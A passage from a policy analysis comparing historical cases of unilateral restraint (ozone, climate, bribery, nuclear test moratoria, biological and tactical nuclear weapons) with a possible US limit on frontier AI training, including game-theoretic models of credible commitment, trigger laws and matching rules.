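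Free-riding is only one possible explanation for the shortfall. Schmidt and colleagues cite a survey in which experts from the UN climate convention and its scientific panel named opposition from special interests most often as an important obstacle, and free-riding less often than most of the other options. In another survey, experts on carbon pricing recommended a higher price for a country acting alone than for the world acting together, provided that the country could also charge for the carbon in its imports. Experts who expected others to exploit a first mover would presumably have recommended a lower price for the country acting alone.

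Unilateral climate policy has had one large effect abroad, which came through cheaper technology and didn't need an agreement. From 2000 Germany paid generous subsidies for solar power. The resulting demand helped Chinese manufacturers expand, and the price of solar panels fell by around 90% during the 2010s. Countries with no interest in matching Germany's spending then bought panels because they were cheap.

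### Bribery: twenty years at a disadvantage

In the mid-1970s, after the Watergate scandal, more than 400 American companies admitted to making questionable or illegal payments, many of them to foreign officials. Congress responded with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, which made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials to win business. No other major exporting country had a comparable law. Into the 1990s, Germany and several other European countries let companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxable income.

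On bribery, the United States acted first, and its companies could lose contracts to foreign rivals that still paid bribes. Critics of an AI limit fear the same kind of loss. The size of the loss is disputed. *Forbidden Payment*, by the economist James Hines (1995), found that American business activity grew unusually slowly after 1977 in countries where bribery was common. Some other studies of American exports found little or no effect.

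The United States sought an agreement almost immediately, but talks at the United Nations had failed by the end of the 1970s. American companies complained about the law, and in 1988 Congress softened parts of it and told the president to pursue an agreement among members of the OECD, a group of mainly rich market economies. This is close to what DeSombre would predict, because companies that couldn't get rid of the rule had a reason to want other countries to adopt it. It took them two decades to succeed.

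The OECD adopted its Anti-Bribery Convention in November 1997. In *Values and Interests* (2002), Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal credit the agreement to an alliance between American business, which wanted equal terms, and people who opposed corruption on principle. Those opponents gained strength in the 1990s. Corruption scandals shook several European governments, the campaign group Transparency International started work in 1993, and the end of the Cold War gave Western governments less reason to tolerate corrupt allies. As with ozone, the United States acted first but needed something to change in the other countries before they would agree.

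Signing the convention didn't end the disadvantage to American companies, because many members were slow to prosecute anyone. The United States then applied its own law to foreign companies that had a connection to its territory or stock exchanges. Siemens, a German company, paid American authorities about $800 million in 2008. *The Long Arm of the Law* (Kaczmarek and Newman, 2011) found that countries whose companies had faced an American case were about 20 times as likely to enforce their own bribery laws. Some of this difference may reflect evidence that American prosecutors passed on, but the response was still stronger than twenty years of American self-restraint had produced.

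In February 2025 President Trump paused enforcement of the act for 180 days, arguing that the law put American companies at a competitive disadvantage. New guidelines in June let cases resume but prioritized those involving criminal cartels, national security or harm to identifiable American companies. Enforcement continued, and in November 2025 a Guatemalan telecoms company agreed to pay more than $118 million. By then Britain, France and Switzerland had set up a joint task force of anti-corruption prosecutors. So the countries that followed the United States into the agreement did not all follow it in relaxing enforcement, though a few years is a short time to judge.

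### Do voters want their country to match others?

Governments may be more willing to match other countries' restraint if voters reward them for it. Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz tested this idea in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (2014) by surveying people in the United States and 25 other countries on how their country should respond to what others did about fossil fuels. Few respondents wanted their own country to cut its use if, and only if, others did. Many more supported imposing economic sanctions on heavy polluters or criticising them publicly, especially if the polluter was breaking a treaty.

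Later experiments in China and the United States point the same way. Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer (2019) found that other countries' failures to meet their commitments are unlikely to undermine public support for the Paris Agreement.

People do care how many countries take part when they judge an agreement as a whole. Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve (2013) showed respondents in France, Germany, Britain and the United States pairs of imaginary climate agreements. The agreements varied randomly in features such as the cost to households, the sanctions, and whether 20, 80 or 160 of the world's 192 countries took part. Support was higher for agreements that included more countries and cost less.

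These results are compatible, because a voter can prefer a broad agreement to a narrow one and still think their country should do its part when others don't. A first mover's own voters may tolerate foreign free-riding for longer than politicians expect, but foreign voters are unlikely to demand matching action merely because another country has moved. All of these experiments concern climate policy, where falling behind has no obvious military consequences, and respondents give up nothing by answering a survey.

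### How frontier AI compares

| | Ozone | Climate | Bribery | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the first mover | Small | Large if cuts are deep | Lost contracts | Lost revenue and possibly a lost lead |
| Substitutes | Available within a few years | Expensive at first, now often cheap | Bidding without bribes | Existing models for many uses, none for new capabilities |
| Key countries | The United States and Western Europe, later China and India | A few large emitters, then many others | The main exporters | The United States and China |
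| Visibility of cheating | Moderate | Fairly high | Low | High for large data centres, lower for what runs in them |
| Military value | Minor | Indirect | Minor | Potentially decisive |

Ozone is most misleading as a precedent on cost. A government that accepted EPA's figures had an overwhelming reason to act even if no other country followed. An American government would have a similar reason to limit frontier training only if it thought the danger was very high. Bribery is a closer parallel because competitors gained what the first mover lost. But the United States could afford to lose contracts for twenty years. If it halted frontier training completely, others would catch up in roughly eight to twelve months, so it couldn't wait even the nine years that ozone took. Slowing down while keeping some of its lead would give it more time, but probably not enough for foreign industries and voters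 to change their minds at the speed they did in these cases.

DuPont could support a treaty because it could sell new refrigerants instead. AI companies under a limit could still sell access to their existing models, but they would have no substitute for customers who want a more capable system. American companies might still come to favour an international limit for the reason DeSombre gives, and more so if it preserved their lead. Chinese officials would probably be at least as suspicious of their support as the Europeans were of DuPont's.

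The number of countries is the most encouraging point. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects that an agreement signed by China and the NATO members might leave out only states with much less ability to develop frontier AI. The ozone figures show how this could change. Growth elsewhere would have removed almost all the benefit of American cuts by 2100, and cheaper chips and better algorithms could do the same to limits on AI much sooner.

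The black market in CFCs shows a cheating problem that limits on AI would share. DeSombre (2000) reports that in some American ports, CFCs were second only to narcotics in smuggled value. Recycled CFCs remained legal and were hard to tell from new ones, so finding the gas didn't prove that anyone had broken the law. Similarly, finding a large data centre wouldn't prove that its owner was training a forbidden model, because the owner could legally use the same chips to serve customers. Violations of AI limits could also matter much sooner. Ozone loss depends on emissions accumulated over decades, whereas Finke notes that the quickest build of a frontier data centre so far took around four months.

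AI differs from all three cases in its military value. Some ozone-destroying chemicals had military uses, but no country could hope to dominate another by making more of them. When Europe delayed limiting these chemicals, the United States lost market share and some ozone, and it lost sales when its allies' companies paid bribes. If China delayed in the same way on AI, the United States might fear for its security long before regulated companies and campaigners could form an alliance.

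## Did unilateral arms restraint bring treaties?

Arms control is a closer parallel to AI than ozone, climate or bribery, because a rival could gain a military advantage from the first mover's restraint. The American psychologist Charles Osgood set out the best-known plan for acting first in those conditions in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962).

Osgood called his strategy Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-reduction, or GRIT. A government announces a small conciliatory step, explains that more will follow, and invites the other side to do something comparable. It then takes the step on schedule, whether or not the other side has agreed to anything. If the other side reciprocates, the next step is bigger. If it doesn't, the government tries a few more small steps of different kinds, and can reverse them if the other side still doesn't respond. *Unilateral Initiatives*, an essay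 on GRIT, stresses that the strategy requires much less of a country than unilateral disarmament. When Osgood spoke to Harvard students in 1961, his examples included withdrawing from some foreign bases (*Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit*, The Harvard Crimson, 1961).

The plan suits rivals who distrust each other because neither has to trust the other before the process begins. In ordinary negotiations, each side reads the other's offers as tricks, so mistrust can block even a deal that both would like. A completed step is harder to dismiss than an offer, and the other side can answer it without appearing to give in to a demand. But some steps can't be both safe and convincing. Matthew Bunn, in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), explains that a step must be small enough not to endanger the security of the country taking it and large enough to convince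 an adversary that something has really changed.

### Nuclear tests: a moratorium, then a treaty

In March 1958 the Soviet Union, having just finished a series of nuclear tests, announced that it would stop testing. The United States was about to begin its own series and went ahead with it. The Soviet offer may not have been sincere. Akalovsky, a former American negotiator, recalls in ADST's *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty LTBT* (2016) that the Soviets had pushed for a permanent ban in 1957 partly because they knew Washington would refuse it.

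American motives were mixed too. President Eisenhower told his advisers in 1954 that a moratorium could put the Russians "on the spot" and improve America's image, but the National Security Archive recounts that the Atomic Energy Commission and senior Pentagon officials thought the United States needed to test to stay ahead. On 21 August 1958, experts from both blocs reported that a network of monitoring stations could detect most tests. The next day Eisenhower announced that American tests would stop on 31 October and invited the Soviet Union to a conference in Geneva (Time's *Who called the Geneva test-ban conference?* gives the dates). The Soviets tested twice more in early November and then stopped too.

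The moratorium lasted almost three years without a treaty. The negotiators disagreed about inspections. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that the Soviet Union resisted them partly because inspectors might have discovered that it had far fewer missiles than it claimed. On 1 September 1961 the Soviets resumed testing, with more than 50 explosions in about two months, including the largest in history. They must have prepared the series while the moratorium was in force. The United States began testing underground two weeks later but needed until April 1962 to resume a full series in the atmosphere, so the Soviets gained several months by breaking the moratorium.

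President Kennedy tried unilateral restraint again on 10 June 1963, when he promised in a speech at American University that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so". By 25 July, negotiators in Moscow had initialled the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which bans tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Bunn says Kennedy was familiar with Osgood's book. Bunn also says that the American halt led directly to the treaty, and that the two sides then made matching cuts in defence budgets, troops in Central Europe and production of nuclear material for weapons.

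Some evidence suggests that the speech made a difference. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had turned down an atmosphere-only ban in 1962 but accepted one on 2 July 1963, three weeks after the speech. He told the American envoy in Moscow that Kennedy's speech was the best by a president in many years. However, the Office of the Historian's *328. Editorial Note* records that Kennedy announced in the same speech that high-level talks would soon begin in Moscow, so the Soviets had agreed to negotiate before they heard his pledge. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments, and Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* attributes the negotiations mainly to public fear of radioactive fallout. American officials also hoped that a ban would make it harder for other countries to develop nuclear weapons. The pledge probably made it easier for Khrushchev to accept a ban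 he already had reasons to want.

The treaty also required little of either side. Neither country had tested in the atmosphere since 1962, and both could keep developing warheads through underground tests. The United States conducted more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it. Leaving out underground tests avoided the dispute over inspections, because a country can detect a large explosion in the atmosphere from outside the tester's borders.

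### A moratorium that the other side ignored

Mikhail Gorbachev went much further than Kennedy. On 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, the Soviet Union stopped all nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. It extended the moratorium several times and let American scientists set up seismic instruments near its main test site. The United States conducted more than 20 tests over the next 18 months, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

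The Soviet halt to nuclear testing is probably the clearest failure of unilateral restraint in the nuclear record, for reasons unrelated to the size of the step. President Reagan's administration wanted to test new warheads and do research for its planned missile defences. It suspected that the Soviets had chosen a convenient moment to stop, after a busy series of tests. It also accused them of breaking the 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests, which was stuck in the Senate over such arguments, as Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* notes.

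Gorbachev did find some support. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off funding for all but the smallest tests as long as the Soviets also refrained, but its leaders dropped the measure before that autumn's summit in Reykjavik. The monitoring by American scientists also set a precedent. In 1988 each government measured an explosion at the other's test site, and both ratified the 1974 treaty in 1990. The moratorium may have helped bring about these steps, but it did not produce the test ban that Gorbachev wanted.

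### How the later moratoria led to a ban

The Soviet Union conducted its last nuclear test in October 1990, and a year later Gorbachev announced another moratorium. This time the United States matched it, but only because of Congress. In 1992 legislators added a nine-month testing halt to a spending bill, along with a plan to end testing by 1996. President George H. W. Bush opposed the halt but signed the bill, which also paid for a large physics project in Texas. The Soviet offer was much the same as in 1985, but the Cold War had since ended and the United States had little need for new warheads.

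Other countries stopped testing later, at times that suited them. France announced a moratorium in 1992, resumed in 1995 for six final tests, and then stopped for good. China tested seven more times between 1993 and July 1996 before announcing its own halt. This resembles the pacing equilibrium in Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which the follower reciprocates restraint only after it has caught up. China had not caught up in the number of tests, but it had apparently finished the warhead designs it most wanted. An observer in 1995 could reasonably have concluded that American restraint had influenced neither country.

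The moratoria made it easier to negotiate the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions everywhere. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva needed consensus to adopt the text, and couldn't reach it mainly because India objected. Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026) describes how supporters then took the treaty to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by vote on 10 September 1996. The US Senate rejected it in 1999.

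The nuclear test ban treaty has still not taken effect because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the nine: the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed without ratifying; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. In all, 179 countries have ratified the treaty. Yet fewer than a dozen tests have taken place in the past three decades, compared with more than 2,000 before, so mutual restraint has lasted for years without a binding treaty.

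The halt in nuclear testing may have lasted partly because it preserves the advantage of the country that is ahead. The United States has conducted more than 1,000 tests and China 45. Experts interviewed in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) expect that if the United States resumed testing, other countries would too, and would use the chance to catch up on nuclear knowledge.

Voluntary restraint on nuclear testing is now under strain. In late 2025 President Trump accused Russia and China of testing secretly, which both deny, and told the Pentagon to start testing "on an equal basis". AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026) reports that Russia replied it would test only if the United States tested first. In November 2026 a Russian envoy urged every nuclear power to keep its moratorium but said it would be "too optimistic" to rule out new tests, according to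 *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (Comănescu, 2026).

Very small nuclear tests are hard to detect. The head of the treaty organisation told reporters that its monitors can pick up even a relatively small explosion anywhere, but a country can muffle one by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The United States recently blew up a tunnel with conventional explosives to learn how to recognise such tests, which it suspects China of conducting (Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*). Even after decades of investment in monitoring, the two governments still disagree about whether China has kept its word.

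### Biological weapons: signatures without compliance

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He extended the policy to toxins a few months later. The government destroyed the stocks and turned its main production site over to civilian research.

Nixon gave up biological weapons, which his advisers considered nearly useless. The effects of a disease depend on weather and chance, and the United States could already deter an attack with nuclear weapons. Biological weapons were also cheaper than nuclear ones, so developing them further risked showing poorer countries how to acquire a weapon of mass destruction.

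The diplomatic response seemed to vindicate him. Britain had already proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone, but the Soviet Union had insisted on dealing with chemical weapons at the same time. In March 1971 the Soviet Union dropped this condition. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975, with the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States as its depositaries. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons but does not provide for routine inspections.

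The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Around 1973 it created Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian laboratories and factories that secretly worked on weapons. The programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The West learned the scale of the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat scientist who defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

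Soviet leaders may have cheated because they thought the Americans were cheating. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, recalled in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and assumed the American programme had merely become more secret. The former American diplomat Raymond Garthoff has argued that the FBI encouraged such beliefs by using double agents to feed false reports to Soviet intelligence. If so, the FBI undermined Nixon's message that the programme had ended.

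Nixon's announcement probably helped to produce the convention, because it removed the main obstacle on the American side and made it awkward for Moscow to keep delaying. It changed the Soviet position in negotiations, but the Soviet weapons programme grew, so the number of signatures makes unilateral restraint look more successful than it was. The United States was still probably no worse off than if it had kept its own programme, because it relied on nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

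### Tactical nuclear weapons: fast and unverified

The largest matched reductions came in 1991 and covered tactical nuclear weapons, which are short-range or less powerful weapons for use on or near a battlefield, such as artillery shells, depth charges and some bombs. On 27 September 1991 President Bush announced that the United States would eliminate all its ground-launched tactical weapons, remove the rest from surface ships and attack submarines, and sharply reduce its stockpile of nuclear bombs. Eight days later Gorbachev announced similar measures, and Yeltsin renewed them for Russia in January 1992. Sokov and Potter estimate in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992* that the two countries removed at least 25,000 weapons from service and dismantled most of them, a deeper cut than any treaty has achieved.

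Bush moved first, but Sokov and Potter find that the two sides had much the same motives. Both feared that Moscow would lose control of Soviet weapons as the country broke apart. An armed nationalist movement in Azerbaijan had already tried to seize some, and the Soviet military had begun withdrawing weapons from most of the republics before Bush spoke. Both governments also wanted to save money, Gorbachev's more urgently. He also hoped that good relations with Bush would help him at home. The American announcement probably made the Soviet cuts faster, wider and easier to defend to the generals, but it seems likely that Gorbachev would have given up some weapons without it.

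This approach was fast, but the announcements were not legally binding, gave no starting numbers, and did not provide for inspections or data exchanges. The two countries soon disagreed about what they had promised. Both had said they would move some weapons to "central storage". The United States took this to mean places far from the bases that could use them, whereas Russia meant any depot run by a particular department of its defence ministry, even one at a naval base. In 2007 the general in charge of that department pointed out that Russia could put the weapons back on its ships if necessary.

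Nobody outside Russia can check how much it cut. Russian officials say 75%, but the figure means little without a baseline. An unofficial estimate of almost 22,000 Soviet weapons in 1991 would imply that more than 5,000 remained after that reduction. In 2004 Russia declared it was no longer bound by the initiatives, but it apparently kept dismantling weapons, and in 2018 it described the initiatives as still fully relevant. It has since acquired many missiles that can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, which makes it even harder to know what it has deployed.

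Gorbachev offered in 1991 to negotiate a binding treaty with verification. The United States wasn't ready to, and the Soviet Union collapsed soon after. Sokov and Potter still judge the initiatives a success, and the alternative might have been years of talks while the weapons stayed in unstable republics. But the United States could have accepted the quick cuts and begun the talks as well.

### Which steps did rivals match?

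| First step | Response | Military value of what the other side would give up | Could outsiders detect a breach? | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American test suspension, 1958 | Soviet halt until 1961 | High | Usually, except for small underground tests | Easy with preparation |
| Kennedy's atmospheric pledge, 1963 | Treaty within weeks | Limited, since underground tests continued | Yes | Easy with preparation |
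| Nixon's renunciation, 1969 | Soviet signature, then secret expansion | High in Soviet eyes | No | Slower once stocks were gone |
| Soviet test moratorium, 1985 | None | High | Usually | Easy with preparation |
| Soviet test moratorium, 1991 | American halt in 1992 | Much lower than in 1985 | Usually | Easy with preparation |
| Bush's tactical cuts, 1991 | Soviet cuts within days | Low | Only partly | Slow after dismantling |

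Whether the other side reciprocated seems to have depended most on the military value of what it would have to give up, and less on how much the first mover sacrificed. Gorbachev gave up far more in 1985 than Kennedy did in 1963, and got nothing comparable in return. A real sacrifice can make restraint more believable, but it doesn't make the other side want its own weapons less. These are only six cases, too few for statistics, and several of them overlap.

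Being able to see what the other side was doing mattered more for compliance than for the initial response. Moscow signed the biological convention and matched Bush's cuts although neither arrangement had inspections. It then violated the convention on a vast scale but largely made the cuts it had promised, perhaps because it wanted to get rid of many of the weapons anyway. A government is unlikely to break an agreement on a weapon it no longer wants, but if it still wants the weapon, others need some way to see what it is doing.

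Domestic politics could delay a response or speed one up. Reagan could ignore Gorbachev's moratorium on nuclear testing because Congress didn't force him to stop testing, but it later forced Bush to stop. Gorbachev could answer Bush's 1991 nuclear arms cuts within days because a small group of officials drafted the reply. A step that is easy to reverse is safer to take, but it also lets the other side secretly prepare to resume, as the Soviets did before their nuclear tests of September 1961.

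### A first step on AI training

By limiting frontier training, the United States would be asking China to give up something that both governments may regard as decisive. The closest case in that respect is 1985, when one superpower stopped nuclear testing and the other continued. The 1991 cuts suggest that a shared danger could change the outcome. Washington and Moscow had both come to see tactical nuclear weapons in a collapsing Soviet Union as a danger to themselves. Chinese leaders might come to see frontier AI the same way if they thought they could lose control of their own systems, and an American first step could then prompt a fast reply.

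AI training is hard to detect from abroad, which makes it more like biological weapons work than nuclear testing. A training run causes no tremor and leaves no airborne traces that foreign instruments could measure. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, could hide among factories that made vaccines, and forbidden training could similarly hide among ordinary work for customers. Until inspectors can tell forbidden training from ordinary work, either China or the United States could announce a matching limit and break it undetected.

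Chinese officials might also doubt an American limit, as Soviet scientists doubted Nixon. A limit that covered OpenAI and Anthropic but exempted military and intelligence projects would invite that suspicion, as would tighter chip controls announced at the same time. Sokov and Potter think Russia might answer a unilateral step today if it addressed Russia's specific concerns, or at least didn't make them worse. China's concerns would presumably include access to chips.

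Osgood's method would start with a step much smaller than a national pause. The United States could, for example, announce that its companies will cut the compute they spend on capability research by a tenth for three months, publish the records, and invite China to choose a comparable step. If China took one, the United States could make a larger cut. But a 10% cut would be almost impossible to see from abroad. Closing a whole data centre to training would be easier to show, but it could have little effect if the work moved elsewhere. Kennedy could choose a part of nuclear testing that was both visible and harmful to the public, but nobody has yet identified an equally suitable part of AI training.

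The United States could also risk being wrong about the Soviet Union because it had thousands of nuclear weapons throughout. Neither the Soviet Union's breach of the testing moratorium in 1961 nor its secret biological weapons programme left the United States defenceless. In AI, the comparable protection is the American lead over China, which would probably disappear within about a year if the United States halted training completely. The full extent of the Soviet biological programme stayed hidden for about sixteen years, but the United States would have to discover a Chinese breach within months to resume training before it lost its lead.

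## How can a country make its restraint believable without losing its bargaining power?

Chinese officials would have little reason to rely on a limit on frontier training that the United States could lift overnight, and no reason to offer anything in return for a limit it could never lift. To be useful in bargaining, a limit has to stay in place if China responds and loosen if it doesn't, and Chinese officials have to believe that both would happen.

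Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, observed that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. Just saying he won't go higher won't convince the seller, but he can make an enforceable bet with a third party that forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying more would then cost him over $21,000 in total, so a seller who knows about the bet must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. This works only if the seller can see the commitment and the buyer can't get out of it. It can also go wrong, because the seller may already have made a similar bet not to accept less than $19,000.

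Another of Schelling's examples is closer to the AI problem. Two projects each cost 3 to carry out, and each is worth 2 to A and 4 to B, whoever does the work. A won't do either project alone, but B gains from each even if it bears the full cost. B therefore does both and comes out ahead by 2, while A gets 4 without paying anything. If B instead offers to do one project only if A does the other, A can pay 3 for benefits worth 4, which leaves A ahead by 1 and B by 5.

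B has to threaten to abandon both projects, although it would rather do both alone than neither. If A expects B to do both anyway, A will wait. A country that plainly wants to limit AI training for its own safety is in B's position. Schelling suggests one way to make the threat believable, which is for the legislature to restrict what its negotiators can concede. If an American statute made the limit depend on a Chinese one, and Congress clearly wouldn't change it in time, American negotiators couldn't agree to the limit without getting a Chinese one in return.

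### Which signals would convince a rival?

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to show that they mean what they say. They can tie their hands by exposing themselves to a later penalty, such as voters' anger, if they break their word. Or they can sink costs by spending money at the outset, for example on mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war.

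Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* added two more signals. Installment costs fall due later whatever the government does, like the upkeep of a foreign military base. Reducible costs come at the start, but the government can recover some of them later, depending on how it acts. In Quek's experiments, all four signals could improve credibility when the costs were high, and reducible costs could do so even when they were low.

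*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies these four signals to a United States that is about to build AI powerful enough to threaten other countries' survival. Rivals might attack first to stop it, so the United States wants to convince them that it would not abuse its advantage. In the paper's model, the United States is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It chooses a signal, which the rival sees before deciding whether to attack. If the rival doesn't attack, the United States gains its advantage and decides whether to exploit it.

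| Signal | When the country pays | Does it reassure the rival in the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, only if it breaks its promise | Yes, if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from dominance |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever it does later | No |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | No |
| Reducible costs | At the start, with a refund if it keeps its promise | Yes, if the forfeit is at least as large as the gain from dominance |

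Sunk and installment costs fail because an aggressive government gains even more from avoiding an attack than a restrained one does. It will accept any such cost that a restrained government would accept, then exploit its advantage anyway. The other two signals can work because they make breaking the promise unprofitable, even when both types of government send them and so reveal nothing about their intentions.

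A change of government can undo this reassurance. Let p be the probability that a later government will value dominance more than avoiding the penalty, c the rival's loss from war, and V its loss from being dominated. The rival holds back only if p is no greater than c/V. A rival that thought domination ten times as bad as war would tolerate at most a 10% chance of such a government.

Patell and Guest conclude that it is very difficult to make a credible promise if rivals are certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it. It becomes more feasible if rivals are unsure about either, and several weak measures together may be enough. One of their more speculative ideas is escrow, in which an independent third party holds something valuable as security. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If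 it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them.

Patell and Guest ask how a country can promise not to abuse powerful AI after building it, and they explicitly leave aside the option of not building superintelligence. The promise they study only has to keep a rival from attacking, whereas a training limit is supposed to persuade the rival to give something up. A promise that the United States could never break would be ideal for their purpose, but if its training limit were equally permanent, it would have nothing left to trade for the rival's concessions.

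The result on sunk costs probably applies here too, because a United States that secretly planned to resume training once China stopped would accept three months of lost progress to be believed. Escrow could also be adapted, with the host cutting off the chips if the United States abandoned its limit while China kept its own. But the loss would have to be large, and the host would need to protect any models on those chips from theft.

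### Four ways to write the law

An unconditional limit reduces the danger at once and is simple to explain, but the United States keeps it whatever China or any other country does. With Gan's original payoffs, a follower facing a paused leader gets 3.2 by racing and 2.5 by pausing, so it races.

A trigger law takes effect once named countries have adopted a comparable limit, so the follower can no longer race against a paused leader. The follower gets a payoff of 2.5 if it adopts a limit and both countries pause, but only 1.0 if it stays out and both race. A trigger law can therefore succeed in a prisoner's dilemma, where pausing first would fail. American states have tried something similar with the National Popular Vote compact, which would change how they choose presidential electors only once states with a majority of electoral votes have joined.

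A trigger law's weakness is that it does nothing until the other country acts. Passing one also requires little sacrifice, so it is poor evidence of sincerity. A follower that formally adopted a limit but raced in secret would still get a payoff of 3.2, so the law needs a reliable way to check compliance before and after it takes effect.

A lapsing limit starts immediately but expires on a fixed date unless other countries match it. This gives China a working example and a deadline. But China could benefit from the extra safety and wait for the limit to expire. In the earlier example of a leader that halts completely, the follower closes 41% of the gap in three months and 69% in six. A lapsing limit should therefore be short, or it should slow training rather than stop it.

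The deadline also has to be believable. The limit's supporters will probably ask Congress to extend it, so the limit should expire automatically. Patell and Guest describe a similar default in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. If a participant reported a serious breach, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure to restore the sanctions in 2025.

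The United States has made its restraint conditional before, in a 1992 law that banned American nuclear tests after September 1996 unless a foreign state tested after that date. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, which lifted the ban, but the United States did not resume testing. Congress had let a test by any country lift the ban, whether or not that country was an important rival. An AI law should name the countries whose conduct could lift its limits.

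### A matching rule in numbers

Under a matching rule, a country tightens or relaxes its limit as its rival does. The AI Futures Project proposes a rule of this kind, in which the United States would tighten its limit if China regulates and relax it if China speeds up.

The simple model behind Barrett's coalition of three shows why matching can work. Each unit of restraint adds 1 to both countries' payoffs, and supplying q units subtracts q²/2 from a country's own payoff. One unit here is a 20% cut in the compute used to make models more capable. The United States and China each cut by 20% when they act separately, and each gains 1.5. If the United States commits to a 40% cut whatever happens, China still cuts by 20%. China gains 2.5 and the United States only 1.

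Now suppose an American law requires the same percentage cut as China makes, with a minimum of 20%:

| Chinese cut | American cut | China's net gain | American net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 20% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 40% | 40% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 60% | 60% | 1.5 | 1.5 |

China does best by cutting 40%, which is also the best joint outcome. The United States now matches each unit of Chinese restraint above the minimum, so China gets twice as much safety from each of those units.

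The minimum must not be too high. If the United States promised at least 30%, China would gain 2.0 whether it cut 20% or 40%. With a higher minimum, China would be better off leaving the rest to the United States. The European Union's climate offer may have had this problem, since it promised most of its cut unconditionally.

In this example, the American promise is harder to believe than the threat. The threat is believable because the United States has no reason to cut by more than 20% if China refuses to. But once China has cut by 40%, the United States could gain 2.5 by going back to 20%, so the law has to make the commitment to match China's cut difficult to repeal. In Schelling's example of two projects, the threat is harder to believe, because B would rather do all the work than carry it out.

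Real countries would also argue about what counts as a matching cut. China might reject equal percentage cuts because they would preserve the American lead. Cutting equal amounts of compute would barely affect the United States. With nine times China's compute, it could match a 40% Chinese cut by giving up only about 4% of its own.

With more than one rival, the law would also have to specify whose limit to follow. If it followed the strictest, one cautious country would be enough to tighten the American limit, but the others could benefit without limiting their own training. A country with no frontier laboratories could even ban training without giving anything up, and that would stop American training. The American limit should therefore depend only on countries with substantial computing power.

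Schelling warns against leaving much room for judgment in a threat, because both sides will look for reasons not to carry it out. In 1950, American aid officials said they would give more money to European countries with sound policies and less to those without. They hadn't set the amounts each country would otherwise get, so nobody could have checked whether they kept their word. A matching law therefore needs a published formula and a body that decides whether a foreign limit satisfies it.

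### Borrowing from treaties

Many treaties have a minimum-participation clause, which delays their obligations until enough countries have joined. To take effect, the Montreal Protocol needed 11 ratifications from parties that accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals. The OECD's bribery convention needed five of the ten largest exporters, together accounting for at least 60% of the ten's combined exports. These clauses reassure each country that it won't be bound while its main competitors stay out.

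They can also discourage free-riding. In the earlier ten-country example, a country that leaves a full coalition raises its gain from 50 to 81.5 because the other nine carry on. If its departure ended the agreement, the country would get only 9.5, so it would stay. This works only if the country believes the others would stop cooperating. They would each get 41.5 by continuing without it and 9.5 by giving up, so they would be tempted to change the clause ending the agreement.

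A high threshold for bringing a treaty into force gives individual countries a lot of leverage. The Kyoto Protocol couldn't take effect until it had been joined by rich countries that together accounted for 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States pulled out, the others couldn't reach this figure without Russia. Russia ratified in November 2004, a few months after the European Union had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. A still higher threshold has kept the nuclear test ban treaty from taking effect.

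Congress could put a similar clause in a national law, so that a limit starts or tightens once enough countries have adopted comparable rules. The clause would have to name China rather than rely on a share of the world's AI computing power. On the earlier figures, the United States has about 74% of high-end computing and China about 8%, so even a 90% threshold could be met without China. A modest unconditional minimum would keep some limits on American training if China refused.

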